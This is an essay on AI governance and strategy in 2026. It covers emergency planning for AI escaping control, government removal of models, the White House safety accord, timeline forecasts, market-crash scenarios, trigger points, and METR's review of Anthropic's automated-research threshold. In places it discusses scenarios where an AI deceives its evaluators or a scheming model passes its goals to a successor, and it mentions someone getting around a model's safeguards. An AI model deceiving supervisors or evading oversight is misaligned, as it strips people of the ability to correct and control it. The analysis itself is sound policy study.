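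Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using such probabilities altogether. It describes estimates of the risk that AI will destroy humanity as speculation disguised as numbers, and points out that governments have to set priorities. This is a fair objection to extreme measures that rest only on a forecast. It is weaker against incident reporting, which is cheap and useful even if the forecasts are wrong, or against restrictions on a model with a demonstrated ability to break into important computer systems.

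### Policy windows

Governments mostly legislate when an opportunity arises, rather than by weighing what they could learn by waiting against the harm of delay. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon described *policy windows*, short periods in which a law becomes possible because people recognise a problem, a solution is available, and the politics are favourable. Advocates can rarely open a window themselves, but preparing a proposal in advance helps because officials in a hurry tend to use what already exists.

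One opened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to an article in Just Security, a legal journal, compulsory review before release gained support that spring, and the director of the National Economic Council suggested vetting models like new drugs. In May, President Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. He signed a revised version on 2 June, about eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. That was much faster than any of the four laws, but the order made nothing compulsory for AI companies.

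The November midterm elections have created another opportunity to pass AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to decide few races. Candidates talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so a bill about losing control of AI may need to be combined with measures on those subjects.

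The president is the main obstacle. He has said that AI companies should police themselves, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The White House accord he signed with AI companies in September could be a way around this. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. A bill that did so would require little that the companies haven't already promised, so it could take effect quickly and would be harder to veto than a new licensing system.

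Congress can also do some useful things without the president, such as requiring officials and company executives to testify. It should probably act in 2027, since the presidential campaign will take up much of 2028.

### What an emergency plan needs

Even a well-timed law can arrive after a sudden leap. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, studied how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. They made ten recommendations, most of which fit under the first, second, fourth and fifth of these headings:

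- **Detection.** Officials regularly interview staff at AI companies, and government auditors work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.
- **A named decision-maker.** Each agency knows its responsibilities, and an emergency unit forecasts dangerous capabilities and alerts the president's security advisers.
- **Legal powers.** Somebody has the authority to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.
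- **Secure channels.** Company staff can reach trained officials through a hotline, and governments can warn one another quickly.
- **Rehearsed options.** Written plans state what sets them off, and regular drills reveal what doesn't work.

None of the ten recommendations is a new power to stop a model, which became the most obvious gap in 2026.

Their first scenario now seems close to reality. In it, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and tests suggest that the next will make it ten times as fast. The company fears its competitors, so it puts the new model to work on AI research, though its evaluators couldn't tell if the model were lying. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which would put Anthropic near the first of these two generations.

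Exercises also point to the difficulty of working out who or what is responsible for an attack. In one scenario from *The Day After AGI*, a series of RAND exercises, players acting as the president's senior security advisers face deadly cyberattacks without knowing whether a state, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI is behind them. The right response depends on who or what is responsible, since threatening to retaliate might deter a state but would not deter an AI. The Hugging Face break-in in July was a mild real example, since OpenAI took five days to say that its agents were responsible.

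The EU has the clearest legal powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, independent scientists can send the Commission formal alerts, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But these powers wouldn't stop an American company from using the model inside its own offices, where a takeoff would begin.

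European countries are also building expertise, though its purpose is clearer in some than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute can test leading models in depth, but it relies on companies' cooperation. Germany is setting up a similar institute, and LawAI, a legal think tank, calls the scope of its mandate the most important open question. The government's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while a senior official has suggested a broader mandate. An institute limited to cybersecurity could miss a leap in AI research.

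### The June order on early access

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was meant to improve detection. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to share such models with the government early.

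According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. A month is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones for an ability nobody expected.

The government reportedly finished the framework in early August, so it can build a testing process in about two months. On Gan's 18-month curve, two months is most of the time AI takes to cover the second half of the distance, so it matters that the process now exists. But its scope is narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research could pass unnoticed, and access before release doesn't help if the danger comes from what a company does with a model internally.

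The administration has also kept the framework secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it, but officials were still refusing in early November. There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, on what grounds and how quickly. Other governments, companies and the public would need to know those rules in an emergency.

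### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The first real test came ten days after the order. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, someone, apparently at Amazon, had reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials feared this would let anyone use the model's hacking abilities. They asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models but did not persuade it.

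On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government later let some trusted partners use the models again. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

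The episode showed that the US government can get a dangerous model off the market within hours, which many people in AI governance had doubted. It also showed how little the government had prepared. Transformer found no formal testing behind the decision and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. An official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security. Officials could have begun that work in April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do.

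The legal basis was weak as well. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the Commerce Department had said that potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it. In May 2025, the administration had rescinded a better-fitting rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports. Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide whether the letter was lawful. A company that expected to reach superintelligence within weeks might go to court instead, and even a short delay there could give it enough time to succeed.

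The letter also restricted only foreigners' access to the models, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept using them for AI research, the most worrying use.

The next case went more smoothly. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and 12 days later it got approval for a broad launch. Officials and companies had evidently learned from the previous case, though OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a company that refused. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the "voluntary" order had in effect created compulsory licensing. The order had stated that this was not its intention, and another article in Just Security argues that a compulsory system would need authority from Congress.

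Improvised licensing is also open to abuse. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing a company it disliked. If people suspect favouritism, companies will have more reason to hide problems from the officials who most need to hear about them.

### The accord and its deadlines

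The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September deals with the companies' own readiness. It calls for four layers of protection: controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

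It did produce a named group of officials. Trump announced an AI task force within a week (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), and the group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. A single chair is an improvement on June, when responsibility was spread across several agencies, but nobody has given him the power to stop a model.

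The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December, after 65 days, the task force and the companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review.

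These dates put outside auditors in place a year before Illinois requires audits, which is an advantage of voluntary agreements. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines they do have. The accord will be useful preparation for an emergency if the companies meet the dates, but governments couldn't set up something similar after a fast takeoff had begun.

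The December meeting also touched on AI companies' recent, unexpected discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". So the government could examine an unexpected result and give the public one answer that the companies also supported. This would be harder if a discovery were dangerous, since announcing it could help attackers.

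### Powers and drills for 2027

The new Congress could grant the missing legal power. The Center for American Progress wants the president to be able to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Amodei would allow a model to be blocked only for risks in his four areas, and would add protection against political favouritism. Such limits would also help the law survive a court challenge, because judges may treat AI software or its output as protected speech, and a licensing system would then need clear criteria and prompt decisions.

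Both proposals focus on releasing or deploying models. To prepare for a sudden leap, the power should also cover a company's internal use of a model for AI research, and it should last long enough for outsiders to test the model. Eighteen days was enough to deal with one way around Fable's safeguards, but might not be enough to find out whether an AI that does most of a company's research is deceiving its supervisors.

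Drills can begin before Congress acts. By the end of January, all six companies should have a team whose job is to notice when a model does something unexpected. The task force could call each team without warning, describe an invented leap in capability, and time how long the team takes to reach someone who can halt a training run.

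## Strategy if progress stalls or transformative AI is decades away

Emergency drills matter most if AI capabilities leap soon, but transformative AI could be decades away. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 put about a quarter of its probability after January 2037. November's evidence makes late dates less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Why progress might slow down

AI might speed up AI research only briefly. In August 2026, Ord argued that an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. AI may be able to do "hill climbing", making small changes to existing methods and keeping those that work. But progress may also need rare creative ideas, such as connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple units), and Ord had seen no sign that AI could produce them. Even if AI had the full range of human research skills, progress might level off as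 the remaining problems got harder.

Ord still considers self-improvement dangerous. A scheming model that helps design its successor could pass on its goals, and if five years of progress happened in one year, the smaller accidents that people usually learn from might not occur.

Results since then count against his doubts. METR thinks AI's help probably accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Ord had praised AI's disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry but thought choosing good questions and inventing new branches of mathematics were harder. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how fast computers can multiply large matrices, with an answer many experts hadn't expected. People had posed both questions, so these results don't contradict Ord's distinction. But if hill climbing can double the pace of AI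 research, a shortage of creative ideas may not hold it back much for now.

Money and chips could also run short. In a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, Kokotajlo said that the largest training run in 2020 cost at most about $5 million, and that this figure had grown about 300-fold in five years. Another 300-fold increase would bring it to $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks companies couldn't afford. He therefore expects progress to taper off if AI hasn't transformed the economy by the end of the decade.

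Growth of 300-fold in five years means tenfold every two years. If spending then grew by only 20% a year, the next tenfold increase would take more than 12 years. But cheaper chips and better algorithms would still help, and money is less scarce than Kokotajlo suggested. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, reports that five technology companies expected to spend about $700 billion on capital investments in 2026. Electricity may be a firmer limit, since a training run much larger than those feasible in 2030 could need over 40% of the US supply.

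Governments might also hold AI back deliberately. Ord thinks leaders will take the danger more seriously once they can see it in existing systems, and that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. He prefers a moratorium, which lasts until somebody makes a compelling case for ending it, to a pause, which people expect to end by itself. A moratorium might get easier to maintain as people got used to it, or it might leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. So far the evidence suggests governments won't impose strict limits, since the main American agreement of 2026 is voluntary and doesn't restrict speed.

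Finally, today's methods might lack something essential. In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment, argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI may need several more major ideas about intelligence, each building on earlier ones. More money and chips would do little to speed up their discovery. In a later debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argued that current AI mostly copies ideas people have already worked out and needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

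According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the forecaster Ege Erdil thinks that acting independently, using common sense and doing routine physical tasks are harder for AI than mathematics or coding. He did not expect US economic growth to pass 5% a year until 2055–2060. Ord adds that trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, whereas an AI learning to run a profitable café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

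Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and fix one weakness at a time. AI also needs only the abilities that speed up research, because it could then help with the rest. He conceded that language models made basic errors when he asked them to prove new theorems, but the November proofs have largely removed that evidence. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The best remaining evidence for a missing ingredient is that AI needs so much data and has not met Epoch AI's standard on ordinary staff work.

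### How the world of 2035 or 2045 could differ

Nine years before Ord wrote Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, there were no large language models, and nobody had published the transformer design behind them. He expects the next nine years to bring changes just as large. By then, a crash may have ruined today's leading companies. China may have invaded Taiwan, depriving the West of its biggest source of chips just as China's own industry matured. Unemployment could be above 10%, and the public might demand rules that no legislature would pass today. The US might no longer be a dependable ally of Europe.

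AI safety experts could also have lost much of their influence because early predictions failed, as Ord fears. By 2045, these changes would have had twice as long to happen.

Plans that depend on particular companies, officials or products lose value when timelines are long. Many of the officials advisers are now getting to know will leave when the presidential term ends in January 2029. Ord advises people to spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead, and to be more open to ideas that wouldn't work in today's world.

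If transformative AI is decades away, work that is useful whoever leads in AI becomes more valuable. This includes basic theory, training a profession of AI auditors, and designing institutions for a world with little work left for people. Longer timelines also give people time to reach senior government posts. Someone who starts a government career at 22 in 2026 will be only 31 in 2035, but 41 in 2045, old enough to run a department. Safety research in China gains even more value. On Taylor's estimates, a safety researcher there is about five times as likely to be in the dominant country if AI research is automated in 2045 rather than 2027.

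The best strategy also depends on what causes the delay. If a shortage of chips slows progress, the AI of 2040 will probably be developed from today's systems, and current methods for monitoring and testing AI will still be a good foundation. If progress requires a new approach, much of that work could become obsolete, and general theory would be a better use of research effort. If regulation slows AI development but doesn't cover chips, available computing power could keep growing, and the resulting compute overhang could make a late takeoff very fast.

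### Preparing for a financial crash

AI shares could crash without AI progress stalling. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq index fell 80% and took 15 years to recover, while the internet kept spreading.

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht explains why this could happen again. Nobody can invest directly in "AI will be important", so investors buy shares in chips, data centres and software companies, and some of these bets can succeed only if others fail. For example, if the companies that build AI models capture most of the profits, companies that sell simple products based on those models will suffer. As the future becomes clearer, some investments will fail, and nervous investors may then sell the rest. Leicht still expects the main developers to keep going, because they have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing power.

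The risk of a crash is substantial. Ramzanali cites an estimate that AI companies would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify the infrastructure planned for the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $17 billion in 2025, though their revenue has since grown very quickly. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a study that used a language model to look for signs of speculation in 170 years of articles from *The Economist*. The study put the chance that AI was in a bubble in September at up to 97%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). However, a bubble can grow for years before it bursts.

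Some campaigners see an AI market crash as their best chance to restrict AI companies. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would become hostile to them, and the public would be angry about the waste. It criticises the AI safety community for placing its people inside institutions instead of organising a public movement, which takes time to build.

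Leicht expects the opposite effect. Many AI policy experts earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than officials expected, so a crash would seem to prove them wrong even if AI kept improving. He advises them to keep quiet for a while, since explaining that they never predicted share prices would only remind people of their earlier claims.

Funding might also become scarcer. Todd warned in *AI stocks could crash* that donors could lose half their capital and that safety organisations need a plan for this, but *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expects funding to survive. Todd's advice is safer because so many donors hold AI shares.

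A crash would probably help regulation in general more than AI safety. Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare its response now, since legislators in a hurry set aside reforms that take time to work out. His proposals include prosecuting fraud, turning abandoned data centres into a public computing service, supporting unemployed workers, and separating the ownership of AI models from that of data centres. None of these is mainly about losing control of AI, but he also proposes a new agency to regulate AI. Safety advocates could draft powers for that agency in advance and justify them with incidents that have already happened, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. The best people to present the proposals would be those without a record of bold forecasts.

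Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could withstand an AI crash better than the United States, partly because its technology companies have more varied sources of funding. American developers might turn to military contracts to survive. A crash could therefore make both Chinese leadership in AI and military AI more likely, even if it delayed transformative AI.

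### Benson-Tilsen's strategy

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. He also thought that AGI within five years would kill everyone because nobody would have solved alignment by then, so he saw most of the hope in AGI arriving later.

He thinks projects that take decades to help would get too little money even if everyone were right to expect AGI soon. Each funder ranks projects the same way and funds the few at the top without checking what others have funded. A project that would help in 30 years but not in ten never reaches the top, so nobody funds it. People then stop proposing such projects, and funders conclude that there are no good ones.

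The slow project he favours is making people more intelligent. He believes alignment needs insight more than money, so exceptionally able people would have a better chance of solving it, or of finding a way to keep AGI banned. He now works on *reprogenetics*, selecting or editing the genes of future children. In a 2026 *FAQ* he concedes that this would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, because the children would still be growing up. But he doubts that raising adults' intelligence would be faster without a huge research programme, since each experiment could take months or years and nobody has a clear method.

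His argument for starting anyway is about probability. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and would be fatal, and that enhanced people would end the danger after 50 years. Ending it after 40 years instead would reduce the total risk by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points.

At 10% a year, the reduction is about 1 point. At the 14% implied by Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, it is about 0.2 points. All these figures assume that the plan works and that a project can save ten years. If the plan had a one-in-five chance of working and a project saved one year, the 5 points would shrink to less than 0.1 points.

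Benson-Tilsen's plan also depends on weakening the norm against genetic enhancement. Ord cites human cloning and enhancement as technologies that societies rejected because they came to think them wrong, and he hopes for a similar norm against the most reckless AI research. Benson-Tilsen expects parents to accept enhancement because it could also prevent disease. He admits that the *FAQ* leaves out ways greater human intelligence might increase the danger from AI. For instance, more brilliant people could build AGI sooner.

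His argument about funding reprogenetics applies equally to foundational theory, or to any other slow project that everyone ranks just below the urgent ones.

### Whether long-term work can wait

If AI is decades away, it may seem that people can prepare for it later, with more money and better knowledge. This is true of some tasks, and the latest date to start each one is easy to work out:

latest start = earliest arrival date for which the work is needed − payoff time

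Suppose a piece of work is needed only if AI arrives in 2040 or later. If the work takes two years, it can wait until 2038 without losing any value. If it takes 15 years, it is already late, and starting in 2031 instead of now would make it useless if AI arrives between about 2041 and 2046. The usual discount for a five-year delay applies, and it is larger on Kokotajlo's forecast than on Ord's. People with shorter timelines therefore have less reason to start a slow project, but more reason to hurry if they do.

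| Task | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training young people | Now | Each group can train the next, and becoming senior takes decades |
| Foundational theory | Now, with a small team | Many steps depend on earlier ones |
| Building trust with Chinese researchers | Now | Trust takes years, and relations between the governments may get worse |
| Drafting laws to propose after a crash | Now | The crash could come at any time |
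| Designing safeguards for a new kind of AI | When researchers know roughly how it will work | Earlier designs would be guesses |
| Winning over the leaders of 2040 | A few years beforehand | Nobody knows who they will be |

Hoping that more people will be available later is a poor reason to postpone recruitment, because they will be available only if somebody recruits and trains them.

Work on how countries could verify an AI treaty should also start now. Ord points out that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done it. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and pulling the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that the US and China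 could destroy matching amounts of AI computing power in a similar way.

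## When new evidence should change the strategy

People can start slow work now and still change plans later, but they should decide beforehand what evidence would make them change. When the evidence arrives they will be busy, and some of them will have reasons to explain it away. A *trigger point* is an observation that people have agreed in advance will change the plan in a specific way.

### The parts of a trigger point

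Imagine a charity that teaches AI safety to university students. If transformative AI were less than five years away, it would do more good by retraining experienced engineers. The charity could build a trigger point on Epoch AI's test of real staff tasks, which every model tested in November failed. It would have five parts:

- an indicator: the share of those tasks on which the best model meets Epoch's standard
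- a threshold: half of the tasks
- a standard of evidence: the same result in two rounds of testing
- an action agreed in advance: moving half the budget to retraining engineers
- someone bound to act: the director, within a month

Without a standard of evidence, people can argue for months about whether AI has passed the threshold. If nobody is required to act, everyone may agree that it has and still do nothing.

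The next step is to work out how much the signal should change the charity's mind. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the charity gives short timelines a 30% chance, and expects to see the signal within a year with probability 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.3 if they aren't. If the signal appears, the chance of short timelines becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 53%.

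If the signal doesn't appear, the chance of short timelines falls to 11%. A single signal could raise the chance from 30% to 90% only if it were 21 times as likely to appear under short timelines as under longer ones, and few indicators are that good.

Whether 53% is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that, by the time the charity learns the truth, switching will have done 10 units of good if timelines are short and 5 units of harm if they aren't. Switching costs 1 unit, and switching back costs d, which the charity pays only if timelines turn out to be longer. If q is the chance of short timelines, it should switch when

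10q > 1 + (1 − q) × (5 + d).

If the charity would lose 1 unit by switching back, it should switch at any q above 44%, so the signal is enough. If it would lose 5 units, perhaps because its teachers would have left, q has to exceed 55%, and the charity should wait for more evidence.

The threshold for switching back is lower. With d = 1, a charity that has already switched should return to teaching students only if q falls below 31%. Between 31% and 44%, it should keep its current strategy so that it doesn't reorganise after every new forecast.

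### Whether there will be a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no signal will make everyone agree it is time to act. His argument is about social pressure as well as evidence. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment (quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*). In one experiment, students in a room filling with smoke responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but much less often when others in the room ignored the smoke.

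Yudkowsky also thought that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to many of the scientists involved. History since then mostly supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once expected to show that AGI was close, such as winning at Go and passing a Turing test. AI has now done these things, but most people didn't conclude that AGI was close.

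Deliberately sounding an alarm about short timelines is also difficult. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) called on the leaders of effective altruism to do so. The writer soon retracted the post as rash and said that an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort that the situation needed.

Ord also expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way. He writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that some ministers will treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they prefer.

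None of this rules out trigger points. The charity in the example acts at 53%, long before it is certain, and only its own staff have to agree on the signal.

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, made the best-known case for applying the same idea to AI companies. Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if its AI gains a specific dangerous ability, and to delay development or release if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when or whether the ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The developer also avoids paying for safeguards long before it needs them.

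### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. It promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it dropped that unilateral promise.

One reason was that AI had reached what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

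Anthropic also said that it couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument about competition is reasonable. Unclear results are a weaker reason, because a developer can agree in advance to treat them as a warning. Anthropic had done this, and added safeguards when it was unsure whether it needed them.

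Under its current policy, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

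### What the threshold required

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was the first big test of the new policy. AI can meet it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way is through a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
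- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers' labour about ten times as productive to achieve this, because experiments also need computing power and the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

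Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, four months before it declared the threshold met. Under the July version, a steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That makes sense, but a company can also use such revisions to delay meeting its own threshold.

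### What METR found

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report on this risk didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI hadn't yet sped up its progress by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

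METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

METR's larger assessment came out the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR attributed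 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

With numbers like these, the answer depends on the standard of evidence. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough bell curve, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 40%. A company would have acted by August if it required only a plausible danger, but would have waited if it insisted on near certainty. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

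Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible, and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect the company commercially. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

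### What followed

On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the word "expect" in the policy allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met before a current model met it. This is useful because the research that causes an acceleration is over by the time benchmarks confirm it. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

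The agreed measures were modest, and none requires slower development. The policy calls for ambitious security research, complete records of AI development, AI searches of those records for suspicious behaviour, systematic alignment tests, and better internal attempts to break the company's safeguards. Much of this was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company finished the work on breaking its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early.

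The policy also requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but only if they cover a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on future models and doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed the threshold, so the declaration may not trigger even this review. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decisions on risk reports, so the people required to act also have to keep the company competitive.

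Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement. The July version was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Yudkowsky's claim holds up fairly well here. A paragraph in a securities filing is a poor fire alarm, even though the Associated Press covered METR's findings the same day, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Even experts' reactions depended on what they had expected. Mowshowitz barely changed his mind, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

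If-then commitments did less well. Anthropic noticed that the condition might have been met, but by then it had removed most of the measures the condition was supposed to trigger. Its own policy suggests fixing this by adding earlier thresholds that trigger milder measures. For example, Anthropic could agree to double the share of its research compute that goes to safety once an outside evaluator estimates a speed-up of 1.5 times, and to hold back its next large training run at 2 times until the evaluator accepts its safety case. METR's whole confidence interval was at or above 1.5, so there would have been much less dispute about whether the first threshold had been met.

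### When the indicator stops working

A trigger point can also fail because the test behind it becomes useless. METR has warned that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the hard tasks, so the test could barely distinguish levels of ability. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress.

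Experiments on people have had problems too. In early 2025, METR collected data showing that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. It began a larger study that August, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

People who set trigger points should therefore name a second indicator and decide what to do if both fail. For a dangerous ability, it is safer to act as if AI has crossed the threshold once the test can no longer rule that out. But for a career choice, where a false alarm could waste years, it is more sensible to wait for another kind of evidence.

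### Evidence in both directions

Most proposed trigger points are about AI arriving sooner. But Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer. People therefore also need to know what evidence would lengthen their timelines.

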